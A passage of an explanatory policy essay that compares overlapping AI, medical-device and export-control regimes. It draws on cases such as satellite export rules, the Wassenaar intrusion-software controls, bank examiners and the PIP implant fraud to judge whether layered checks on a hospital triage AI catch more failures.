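Deemed compliance covers only the Act's governance track for high-impact systems. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, from a privacy professionals' association, identifies two other tracks, transparency for generative and high-impact AI and safety for frontier models. The company must still tell users in advance that the product relies on generative AI. The decree's threshold for the frontier track is 10^26 operations, as in California and New York, with further conditions, so a model trained with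 3 × 10^25 operations would fall outside that track too.

Enforcement is also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticised the September 2025 draft of the decree for delaying the law's consequences and narrowing its reach so much that its regulatory functions became largely symbolic. That criticism is too harsh for the triage system, because the device authority can still refuse permission to sell it. It is fairer for the rules on the model, which has no second regulator.

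## What does the classification of dual-use goods show?

Under South Korea's AI law, a company can reuse work it has already done under device law. Export control has a simpler rule for overlap. When several descriptions fit one item, the exporter checks them in a fixed order and stops at the first that applies.

The problem comes up often because export control deals largely with dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A thermal camera can find a lost hiker or aim a rifle, so it may match entries on both a weapons list and a civilian technology list.

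### The American order of review

The United States has two main lists. The State Department runs the Munitions List, which covers weapons and other military articles. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774* sets out the order in which an exporter must check them:

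1. The exporter looks at the Munitions List. If the item is there, the State Department's rules apply and the exporter can ignore the Commerce list.
2. If it isn't, the exporter checks the Commerce entries for spacecraft and for the "600 series", which hold items that used to be on the Munitions List. These entries beat every other Commerce entry.
3. The exporter then goes through the remaining entries in the relevant category, such as electronics or lasers.
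4. An item that matches nothing gets the residual label EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations. Most ordinary goods end up here, and most of them can leave the country without a licence.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a Munitions List entry that names an item takes precedence over a general entry for parts "specially designed" for something else if the item fits both.

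The order dates from a reform that the Federal Register (2013) published in April 2013, when the government was moving less sensitive military items to the Commerce list. BIS's *Commerce Control List Order of Review* (2014) explains that the new entries and a new definition of "specially designed" changed the sequence in which exporters had to check the list. As a result, each item has one classification and one department to ask for a licence, so nobody has to decide whether the camera is "really" military.

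### When is a part "specially designed"?

Many entries cover parts that are "specially designed" for a listed item. Without a definition, the phrase could cover every bolt in a fighter jet. The 2013 reform defined it with a two-stage test, which BIS calls "catch" and "release".

The catch stage covers an item if its development gave it properties that are peculiarly responsible for the performance described in the entry. It also covers any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item. The release stage then releases some of these parts, including minor ones. BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* gives screws, springs and wire as examples. A part is also released if an equivalent part with the same function and performance is already in production for an unlisted product.

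Suppose a company makes a cooling fan for the radio in an armoured vehicle. The catch stage covers the fan because the vehicle is a listed item, but the release stage releases it if the company already makes the same fan for delivery vans. According to BIS, complete products have no separate release stage, and the only question is whether the product has the peculiar properties.

An exporter can also obtain a release by showing that it developed a part for both listed and unlisted products, but it needs documents from the time of development. Medical device law relies more on what the maker declares in its instructions and advertising. Records written before anyone knew which classification would be convenient are harder to manipulate, and the AI Act's authorities could ask for similar documents when a company describes its triage software as only a queueing tool.

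### A heart monitor with encryption

Hospitals buy portable monitors that encrypt patients' heart traces and send them over the internet. Encryption is a controlled technology because armies and spies also use it. The main entry for encryption covers certain products that keep data confidential with symmetric keys (the same key locks and unlocks the data) longer than 56 bits. Almost all modern devices use longer keys, so these monitors seem to need the same treatment as a secure military telephone.

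An American exporter would find nothing suitable on the Munitions List or among the spacecraft and 600 series entries, and would then reach the information security part of the Commerce list. A note there excludes commodities and software specially designed for medical end use, even if they incorporate a listed encryption item.

Here, being "specially designed" takes a product out of the encryption entries instead of bringing it under control, so BIS instructs exporters to apply only the catch stage of the definition. The monitor therefore falls outside those entries if its development gave it properties peculiar to its medical function, and a device built to record and interpret heart traces easily meets that test.

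If the monitor contains other listed parts, such as a fast signal converter, a separate statement on medical equipment still gives the finished device the EAR99 label, unless the list controls those parts because of nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The parts must also be essential to the monitor, normally sold with it and exported with it, so a company can't get the same treatment for a separate shipment of encryption modules by calling them "monitor accessories".

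The EU reaches a similar result in a different way. Annex I of Regulation (EU) 2021/821 lists dual-use items in ten categories, while member states keep their own lists of military goods. The annex's encryption entry exempts equipment in a "connected civil industry application", such as a networked medical device. The security functions must serve only that application, use published or commercial standards, and be hard for the user to change. The American note depends mainly on the medical purpose, whereas the European exception also depends on what somebody could do with the encryption.

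The EU list also has a general rule that exporters can't avoid controls by putting a controlled component inside uncontrolled goods if the component is the principal element of the goods and could feasibly be removed. To decide whether it is the principal element, authorities weigh its quantity, value and technical know-how against the rest of the goods. The rule resembles the FDA's primary mode of action test, except that the deciding part is the most sensitive one, not the most therapeutic.

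American military rules treat components in the opposite way from the medical notes. A part on the Munitions List generally remains under the State Department's control even when built into a civilian product. In 2006, Boeing agreed to pay $15 million over exported airliners that fell under arms rules because they contained a small motion sensor then on the list.

Export law therefore treats a sensitive component inside an ordinary product in two ways. The encryption is not controlled once it is inside the monitor, but the sensor made the whole airliner subject to export control. The AI Act treats the triage system in a third way. The duties attached to the model still apply inside the product, and the product has duties of its own.

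### How end use brings an item back

The monitor is labelled EAR99, but under the last step of BIS's order, an unlisted item may still need a licence because of its destination, buyer or use. If the company knows that a laboratory wants forty monitors for work on nerve agents, it needs a licence for them.

Article 4 of the EU regulation works in much the same way. An unlisted item needs an authorisation if the national authority has told the exporter that the item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that is aware of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. Article 5 adds a rule for surveillance technology that might be used for repression.

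Lawyers call these "catch-all" rules. (BIS's glossary also uses the term for entries covering unnamed parts.) Catch-all rules let the lists stay short and precise because they can still cover items the lists wrongly omit. Paragraphs 1a and 1b of Article 6 of the AI Act work similarly, since 1b brings back dangerous efficiency tools that 1a would exclude.

An exporter can read a list of controlled goods in an afternoon, but it may have to investigate a buyer to find out how the goods will be used. A hospital supplier with 200 foreign customers can't visit them all, so it usually relies on signed statements and databases of suspicious companies.

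### Satellites

Commercial satellites show what happens when a legislature puts an item on the wrong list. Presidents moved them to the Commerce list during the 1990s, completing the transfer in 1996. In February of that year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed just after launch. American companies helped to investigate, and Congress feared that their advice would also improve Chinese missiles. In October 1998, it passed a law that moved all commercial satellites and related parts to the Munitions List, effective 15 March 1999.

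Television satellites and many of their parts now needed the same kind of licence as weapons. European manufacturers began to offer satellites without American components on the arms list, and China launched one of these in July 2007. In a survey the Commerce Department ran for the Air Force that year, companies attributed about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 to the arms rules. These are the companies' own estimates, and a company rarely knows for certain why it lost an order, but it is plausible that the rules reduced sales.

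The stricter list also didn't prevent misclassification. Aeroflex, an American electronics maker, agreed in 2013 to pay $8 million after exporting radiation-hardened chips that it had treated as subject to Commerce Department controls.

Because Congress had fixed the classification by statute, officials couldn't correct it. In January 2013, Congress gave the president back the power to change it. BIS and the State Department published new rules in May 2014, and most of them took effect that November. Satellites with certain military or intelligence capabilities stayed on the Munitions List, and the rest moved to the spacecraft entries, which are part of the second step of the order of review. The ban on sending them to China remained.

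In an order of review, a mistake near the top is serious because once the military list covers an item, the rules further down don't apply, however well they fit. When regimes apply cumulatively instead, a badly drafted one adds needless work but doesn't displace a better one.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013, the 41 countries that then coordinated their export lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". The term broadly means software that gets past a computer's defences and then takes data or changes how programs run. The countries were targeting the trade in spyware for governments that hack journalists and dissidents.

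The countries listed the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it. They didn't list the software itself, which would have made every infected laptop a controlled export. The technology listing caused trouble for security researchers because "technology" in export law includes technical information. A researcher who finds a security flaw often writes a working attack to prove the flaw is real, then sends the attack to the software's maker. If the maker is abroad, the message could count as an export of technology for developing intrusion software.

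BIS proposed American rules in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments, many from security researchers and companies. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship from a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal complications. The United States never adopted the proposal and went back to negotiate. In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the software entry to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. BIS published its own version of the rules in October 2021, with a further exception for legitimate security work, and they took effect in March 2022.

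The original rule would have affected the triage system if a researcher in Boston had found a way to break into the hospitals' software and the company's engineers were in Dublin. The researcher might have needed a licence before explaining the flaw to them. The duties would not strictly have contradicted each other, because a licence could be granted, but the hospitals could not safely leave the flaw unfixed while an official reviewed the application.

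Export control officials wrote a description that fitted the spyware they wanted to stop, but only people who fix security holes for a living noticed how much of their own daily work it also covered. This history supports consulting other fields early. Correction can also be slow. Four years passed before the rule was amended, and more than eight before American rules applied.

### Overlap select agents

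The overlap in American rules on dangerous pathogens is much closer to that of the triage system, because two authorities impose continuing duties on the same laboratory. "Select agents" are microbes and toxins that the government considers a severe threat. The Department of Health and Human Services regulates those that endanger people, and the Department of Agriculture regulates those that endanger animals or plants. Those that do both, such as the anthrax bacterium and Nipah virus, are called "overlap select agents" and are on both departments' lists.

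Congress anticipated the duplication and, in the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, told the departments to coordinate and accept a single registration for these agents. A laboratory with anthrax applies on one form to either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, and receives one certificate for up to three years. It reports a theft, loss or accidental release to either agency immediately and submits a form within seven days. The two sets of rules are nearly identical, so an inspector from one agency can check compliance with both.

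The single registration removed the duplicate paperwork and kept both departments' laws in place, but it couldn't make up for what both laws left out. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, an Army laboratory made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors from 2004 to 2015. The Army believed that radiation had killed the spores. The rules exempted killed material, but until 2017 neither agency had detailed requirements for proving that it was dead. The office also reported in 2017 that the programme lacked a joint strategic plan, and that both agencies had select agent laboratories of their own, which raised doubts about the programme's independence.

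The company could use a shared point of contact like this for the triage system. After the faulty update, it could file one incident report with either the device authority or the AI Office, and the recipient would have to pass it to the other. Having one authority inspect on behalf of both would be much harder. That arrangement suits the pathogen agencies because both want a laboratory to keep the microbe contained, and their inspectors need much the same training. But someone who can judge clinical evidence on chest pain can't necessarily tell whether a model helps cyberattackers.

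### Export controls reach AI models

In January 2025 BIS added model weights (a model's parameters) to the Commerce list. The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a licence for most destinations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. Caixin (2025), a Chinese business publication, reports BIS's argument that sending advanced models abroad, even to users in allied countries, made it more likely that countries of concern would get them.

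The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

In June 2026 the government used export law against models again, this time by letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts that the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) carried the company's explanation the next day. (By November Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.2.)

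The government did not publish the legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it was probably an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company without the usual public consultation. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Under the related "deemed export" doctrine, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign engineer in its California office is treated as exporting it to the engineer's own country.

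Rozenshtein finds this authority plausible for the weights but doubtful for the running model. When a customer uses a model over the internet, the weights never leave the developer's servers, and American export law has not traditionally covered foreign use of such services. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law was inadequate. R Street, a think tank that favours limited regulation, objects that nationality checks are unworkable for a cloud service and that an American could pass the model's answers to foreigners anyway. That is a strong argument against a nationality rule but a weaker one against controlling the weights, since a stolen or exported copy keeps working wherever it goes.

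China's draft of 16 October 2026 would cover 23 AI technologies, out of 40 additions to its export catalogue. Of the 40, it would prohibit 14 and restrict 26, meaning that exporters could apply for a licence. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese magazine, the draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its training used at least 10^26 operations.
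- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities are among the top ten in the world.

The last test is unusual because an unchanged model can stop meeting it when competitors release better models. An exporter would have to check the ranking again before each new contract.

The draft also classifies AI by training data and use. Models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" are restricted, and those trained on "core data", the most sensitive category, are prohibited. An AI agent that performs well enough is normally restricted. It becomes prohibited if it mainly serves China's critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. End use therefore raises the level of control on the same technology, whereas medical use lowered it in the heart monitor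 example.

China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) says the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to abroad. If a company trained the triage system's model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell the system to a foreign hospital, much depends on how it delivers the software.

| Delivery to a hospital abroad | US rule of January 2025 (withdrawn) | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
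| Nurses use it over the internet | No export of weights | Outside the controls |
| The company installs it on the hospital's servers | Licence needed for most destinations | Licence needed |
| The company publishes the weights for anyone | Outside the controls once published | Automatic licence; already published models are exempt |

The public could comment on the Chinese draft until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register certain transfers in advance, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

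One of the ministry's stated aims is to prevent misuse, including AI that writes malicious software on its own. But the exemption for internet access does little for that aim, because a criminal abroad can use a powerful model through a website without holding its weights. The exemption makes more sense if the main aim is to keep the technology itself in Chinese hands. Qureshi and colleagues suggest adding protein models to the EU's export list, but that would also leave a gap, because export controls don't stop misuse within the EU.

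### What would an order of review do to the triage system?

Under a similar order of review for the AI Act and device law, a company would check device law first and stop if it applied. A single authority would then handle the whole product, as the State Department does with a missile.

But both American lists exist to control who receives sensitive goods, and the Munitions List is generally stricter, so an item that moves to it from the Commerce list loses little protection. Device law doesn't contain a stricter version of the rules on models. If the company applied only device law, the notified body would test whether the software recognises heart attacks, but nobody would check whether its model helps people plan cyberattacks. Applying only the model rules would leave the heart attack detection untested.

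Export law's order also applies only within export law. An EAR99 heart monitor still needs the FDA's permission before hospitals can buy it, and HIPAA still covers the patients' data. The exporter chooses one export classification but must also comply with every other law that applies.

The other difference is timing. An export licence mainly settles who may receive an item, and it does so before the transfer. It can carry conditions, and exporters must keep records for years, but BIS doesn't require anyone to check whether the monitor still reads heart traces correctly two years later. Most of the duties on the triage system come after the sale and fall on several parties, so even a good classification decision can't fulfil them. The company has to watch for faults, the hospital group has to train nurses and keep logs, and both have to report a death.

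The June 2026 order shows how poorly a decision about access can suit software that people depend on. If the triage system had run on one of the two models, every hospital using it would have lost its triage ranking that Friday evening, including hospitals whose staff were all American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to review how far they had built such models into their tools and to plan for business continuity. Hospital groups covered by critical infrastructure law already have a duty to do that planning.

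Some of the method would still help. A numbered sequence of questions could guide the company through Article 6 of the AI Act, from whether the software is itself a regulated product to whether its failure would endanger anyone, as long as the company combined the answers to all the questions instead of stopping at the first match. Official rulings would help too. American exporters can ask BIS to classify an item, and its regulations allow 14 days for an answer, although difficult cases take longer. If two lists might apply, the State Department decides which one does. The AI Act gives a provider no comparable right to a binding answer before it invests in clinical trials.

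## Do overlapping regimes catch more failures than one?

An order of review would leave the triage system with checks on the device or on the model, but not both. The loss to the hospitals would depend on how many more failures a second set of checks would catch. Political scientists and safety engineers have disagreed about this for decades, and simple arithmetic explains most of the disagreement.

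### The case for spare checks

Martin Landau, an American political scientist, opened a 1969 essay with a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned. The pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate and landed. Landau described an airliner as "a very redundant system" and thought governments should learn from it, though reformers at the time saw duplicate agencies as waste. He argued that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors, in a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021).

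Jonathan Bendor applied the idea to real agencies in *Parallel Systems* (1985), a study of public transport in three American metropolitan areas. In Minneapolis and St Paul, two agencies favoured different transport plans, so each had a reason to look for mistakes in the other's forecasts. Bendor also showed that a second check can be useful without being fully independent, as long as it sometimes catches what the first one misses. Three metropolitan areas are a small sample, though, and rival planners have stronger motives to find errors than most safety inspectors do.

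In the best-known picture of layered defence, by the British psychologist James Reason, each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Reason distinguished mistakes by people at the scene, such as a pilot or nurse, from older weaknesses such as bad design or understaffing. The older weaknesses are more dangerous because one of them can open holes in several slices.

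Nuclear engineers use a stricter version of defence in depth. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes five levels of defence, from preventing faults to limiting the harm from a release of radiation. Designers should keep the levels as independent as practicable, so that the failure of one doesn't cause the next to fail.

Suppose three reviewers check 1,000 faulty products in turn, and each misses 20% of the faulty products that reach them. The first reviewer passes 200, the second passes 40 of those, and the third passes 8 of the 40. Together they miss 0.8%, and a single reviewer would need a miss rate 25 times lower to match that.

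### Faults that get past everyone

In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after an earthquake cut its outside power. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators kept supplying electricity. The generators backed one another up, but the same flood disabled nearly all of them or the switchgear they needed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect of common causes with a beta factor, the share of each safeguard's failures that has a common cause. Suppose it is a tenth for the three reviewers. Each still misses 200 faults in 1,000, but all three now miss the same 20, perhaps because they read the same misleading test report. Of the other 980, each reviewer misses 180, and all three miss about 6 of the same faults by chance. The total missed by all three is about 26, or 2.6%.

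That is more than three times the earlier figure, although no reviewer has become worse. A fourth reviewer would lower the new figure only to about 2.1%, and no number of reviewers could bring it below 2%, because all of them would miss the 20 shared faults. Replacing the test report would help more than adding reviewers who read the same one.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can also make things worse. Many experts had called for more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan pointed out that a new guard might help thieves. If, for illustration, one guard in a thousand would do so, a force of ten has about a 1% chance of including such a guard, and a force of a hundred has almost a 10% chance.

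A similar problem could arise with the triage system. Each reviewer who gets a copy of the model's parameters gives thieves another chance to steal them.

Sagan's second worry was that people take more risks when they believe a backup will protect them. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals in each joint of its booster rockets. NASA had stopped classifying the second seal as a reliable backup in 1982, but the rocket's maker still cited it when recommending a launch on a very cold morning in January 1986. Both seals failed and seven astronauts died.

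### Reviewers who rely on one another

Sagan's third mechanism, which he called social shirking, is the most relevant to regulators. People tend to check work less carefully when they know that two colleagues will also check it. If three reviewers each rely on the others and miss 60% of the faults, together they miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. One careful reviewer who misses 20% would do slightly better and cost a third as much. The three do worse than that reviewer once each of them misses more than about 58%.

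Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a generic security force as managers add guards. The results support two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the common fault. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible under its assumptions, but not how often it occurs in real agencies.

The Boeing 737 MAX was a case of something like mutual reliance. The US Federal Aviation Administration left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff, and foreign authorities accepted much of the American work under mutual recognition agreements. None of them stopped software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019 and the EU followed the next day, both before the American authority did. The foreign authorities had done little to find the fault, but their separate power to ground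 the plane still protected passengers.

Whether overlapping reviewers put in less effort depends on their aims. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) uses a game-theoretic model in which agencies choose how hard to work, whereas earlier theorists had taken each agency's behaviour as given. In the model, extra agencies help a legislature when the agencies' aims differ from its own. If one agency already shares the legislature's aims, adding others can produce worse results than relying on that agency alone, because each then has a reason to leave the work to the others.

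The legal scholar Jacob Gersen was more optimistic in a 2006 article on overlapping jurisdiction. A legislature can give two agencies the same field so that they compete, which gives each a reason to build expertise. This could push the reviewers' 60% back towards 20%, or below it. But it requires a reward, such as wider authority for the agency that does better. The AI Act offers no such reward, because the AI Office oversees the model and the device authority oversees the triage system.

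### Who can stop the product

All these figures assume that each reviewer looks for the fault and that any one of them can stop the product. If the second assumption is false, the result can reverse.

| Arrangement of three reviewers | Each misses | Faults that reach customers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and any one can stop the product | 20% | 0.8% |
| The same, but a tenth of each one's misses has a common cause | 20% | 2.6% |
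| Independent, but two must agree to stop it | 20% | 10.4% |
| Each relies on the others, and any one can stop it | 60% | 21.6% |
| Independent, but all three must agree to stop it | 20% | 48.8% |

One careful reviewer with a veto misses 20% of failures. A committee that needs unanimity to stop a product misses more, because one member's mistake is enough to let the product through.

Vetoes also block safe products. If three independent reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of safe products and any of them can veto, together they reject about 14%. Delaying good triage software can also lead to deaths in a hospital whose nurses are overwhelmed. The percentages here are illustrative. Nobody knows how many faults a notified body misses, and the figure would be different for a mislabelled screen than for an obscure bias in the data.

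### Coordinating without copying

American legal scholars have mostly paid more attention to friction between agencies than to how agencies back each other up. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, explain why lawmakers so often divide one problem among several agencies, and doubt that merging the agencies would resolve the difficulties this creates. Their report for a federal advisory body, *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities*, describes tools such as duties to consult, formal agreements and joint policymaking. In 2010, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the federal road safety agency issued joint rules on cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy.

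Coordination can weaken layered defence if it goes too far. Two authorities learn more by exchanging incident reports, but if they also adopt each other's conclusions, an error by one becomes an error by both. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *The Functions of Overlapping Pollution Control Federalism*, argue for considering overlap separately for each function of government. On that approach, the device authority and the AI Office should share raw evidence about the triage system, such as logs and test results, but judge it separately. They would need to coordinate again before giving orders, so that the company doesn't receive incompatible ones.

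### American banks under two examiners

Banking offers rare measurements of how two regulators apply the same rules to the same organisations. State-chartered banks answer to their state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* counted about 5,000 of these banks in 2012. State and federal examiners usually take turns examining each bank every 12 or 18 months. They rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5.

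*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses bank ratings from 1996 to 2010. Banks can normally choose their charter, and with it their regulator, so a simple comparison of state and federal ratings would mislead. The paper avoids most of this problem by comparing each bank's ratings under state and federal examiners, who take turns on a fixed schedule.

Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 69% of the more serious ones, which left a bank with a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. During federal turns, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

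Federal examiners acted on problems that state examiners had let pass, even though the rules were identical. The economists traced the difference partly to local interests. When state unemployment rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), state examiners became about 50% more lenient relative to federal ones. State examiners were also more lenient in states that spent less on training. The economists found no support for the idea that state examiners were corrupt or hoped for jobs at the banks.

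The rotation itself also weakened supervision. Before it began, both kinds of examiner generally inspected a state bank every year. The economists followed state banks for two years before and two years after the change and compared them with similar banks that had a single federal regulator throughout. After the change, the state banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans. The economists interpret this as more lenient supervision, assuming that the stricter examiner had prevailed when both were present.

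In a hypothetical example, a strict examiner misses 20% of problems and a lenient one misses 40%. If they examine a bank together, they miss 8%, provided that either can act alone and their misses are independent. If they alternate, they miss an average of 30% a year. The next examiner may find what was missed, but a failing bank can get worse in the meantime. A lenient examiner can also undo a strict one's downgrade, and the upgrades suggest that this happened.

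Only banks rated 1 or 2 qualified for the rotation, so the figures describe fairly healthy banks. The evidence on consequences is weaker than the evidence on ratings. Banks that federal examiners rated more harshly than state examiners did were more likely to get into serious trouble later, which suggests the federal examiners were often right. But examiners' leniency did not vary randomly across states, so other differences between the states could explain part of the pattern.

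### The fertiliser plant in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at a fertiliser store in the town of West, Texas. About 20 minutes after the first report, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded, killing 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injuring more than 260 others. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) examined how the storage conditions turned the fire into an explosion and what regulators had known about them. The Board left the cause of the fire open, but federal investigators later concluded that somebody had started it deliberately.

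The company stored two dangerous chemicals. Ammonia gas can poison a neighbourhood if a tank leaks, and ammonium nitrate can explode when it is hot and contaminated. The company kept the nitrate in wooden bins in a building with no sprinklers. Several public bodies had rules that might have applied:

| Rules | Ammonia | Ammonium nitrate |
|---|---|---|
| Process safety standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Listed, but the company was exempt as a retailer | Not listed |
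| OSHA's standard on explosives | Not covered | Covered, but few people in the industry knew it |
| EPA's risk management rule | Covered | Not listed |
| Texas air permits | Required | No part in the accident |
| Department of Homeland Security's rules against terrorism | Not the issue here | Covered, but the company never reported its stock |

Only two of the five sets of rules could have dealt with the nitrate, and neither did. OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985. Homeland Security didn't know the nitrate was there, although the company held about 60 times the reporting threshold. So multiplying a 20% miss rate across all five sets of rules, which gives 0.03%, overstates the protection they provided.

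Partial regulation may also have directed attention to the wrong hazard. The Board found that employees and emergency responders knew more about the dangers of ammonia than of ammonium nitrate, and linked this to the EPA's rule, which covered only the ammonia. The company had listed the nitrate in a 2012 report for emergency planners, but the local fire department hadn't trained for a fire at the plant. The Board's chairman blamed the company and the "inability of federal, state and local regulatory agencies to identify a serious hazard" (McLaughlin, *West fertilizer plant blast that killed 15 ‘preventable,’ safety board says*).

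Inspections worked where they took place. EPA inspectors cited the company for failing to refile its ammonia plan, and in 2006 Texas inspectors cited it for having no air permit for ammonia. Each authority found a problem that the other had not raised. Afterwards the company obtained a proper plan and started maintenance and inspection programmes for the ammonia. The owners would probably have done something about the nitrate if an inspector had cited them for it, but they didn't always respond to criticism. An insurer dropped them in 2010 because they hadn't followed its safety advice, which included replacing corroded wiring.

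West is therefore poor evidence that overlapping checks fail. The checks there were adjacent, with a gap between them, and two relevant rules were not enforced.

### The implants a notified body passed

Medical devices provide a clearer case of a second authority catching what the first had missed. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its approved file. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never inspected the implants or the business records.

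Staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. In March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants had increased, the French device authority sent its own inspectors. They found the silicone, and the authority halted sales that month. By then hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

The French authority found the fraud because it started from different evidence. The notified body had the company's file, which was in order, while the authority had complaints from surgeons. A second notified body reading the same file would probably have missed the fraud too. The Medical Devices Regulation now requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years.

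### Which checks on the triage system are independent?

In the earlier example, the triage software misunderstands older patients' words for chest pain. The system passes many checks on paper, but most of them rely on evidence from the same company.

| Check | Main evidence | Chance of catching this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body, under device law | The company's clinical file and test data | Good only if the test data include such patients |
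| Same notified body, under the AI Act | Mostly the same file, with questions about how representative the data are | Better, because the questions differ |
| AI Office, for the model | The company's model documentation, plus any tests of its own | Low, because it looks for other dangers |
| Hospital group, before buying | Certificates and the company's answers | Low, unless the group runs its own test |
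| Nurse, during use | The patient | Good in the waiting room, poor if the nurse trusts the ranking |
| Device authority, after sale | Reports from the company and hospitals | Good eventually, after patients have suffered |

The notified body's two assessments give less protection than two independent checks. It is useful that they cover different questions, but under the single procedure one organisation may answer them all from the same documents. If each assessment misses 20% of faults and half of those misses come from the shared documents, about 11% of faults will get past both, compared with 4% if the assessments were independent.

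The notified body can narrow that difference by using separate teams or running tests on data the company hasn't seen. But it has a commercial reason not to be too strict, because the company chooses and pays it. Under Ting's model, a second authority with different aims is worth having in this situation.

The model is a larger common cause of failure. Suppose some of the test cases were in its training data, so that it did well on them partly from memory. The company might not know this, and the same inflated accuracy figure would appear in the device file, the AI Act documentation and the hospital group's purchasing papers, where three careful readers would accept it. A separate device maker that rented the model would also depend on the developer's information. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office avoid this dependence by evaluating a model itself or appointing independent experts,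 but it would mostly be looking for systemic risks.

The power to stop the product is stronger. The notified body can refuse a certificate, the device authority can order the system off the market, the Commission can restrict the model, and the hospital group can refuse to buy. These powers become harder to use once emergency departments depend on the software. An authority that would readily have refused a certificate may be reluctant to switch off a system that five hospitals use every night.

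Lawsuits add a check by people with different motives, since a bereaved family has little reason to accept the company's account. The new Product Liability Directive also lets courts order the company to disclose evidence. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* defends letting both private claimants and public authorities enforce the same law, against the usual view that duplicate litigation is wasteful. But lawsuits, like the device authority's check, usually begin after someone has died.

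Before that, the hospital group could create an independent check by running the software in the background in five hospitals for four weeks, while nurses triage as usual without seeing the ranking. At the invented rate used earlier, ten heart attacks a week in each hospital, the trial would cover 200. The group would expect about four misses if the company's promised miss rate of 2% were right, and about ten at the real rate of 5%. A system that missed 2% would produce ten or more misses less than once in a hundred such trials.

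The AI Act doesn't require a hospital to run this trial. The trial would also need work that the software can't do, because staff would have to follow up every patient and record the final diagnosis without relying on the ranking they are testing.

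## Should one regime absorb the others?

Even with shared files and better coordination, device law and the AI Act both still apply. Many device makers would rather follow device law alone, with any AI requirements written into it. EU legislators argued about this for the first half of 2026 and reached different answers for machinery and for medical devices. A pending revision of device law has since reopened the question for medical devices.

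### How machinery left and medical devices stayed

The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025. According to *AI Act deal lands* (2026) by MedTech Europe, the European trade association for device makers, the amendments kept the Act as one law for all sectors and mainly offered manufacturers a delay until standards and guidance were ready.

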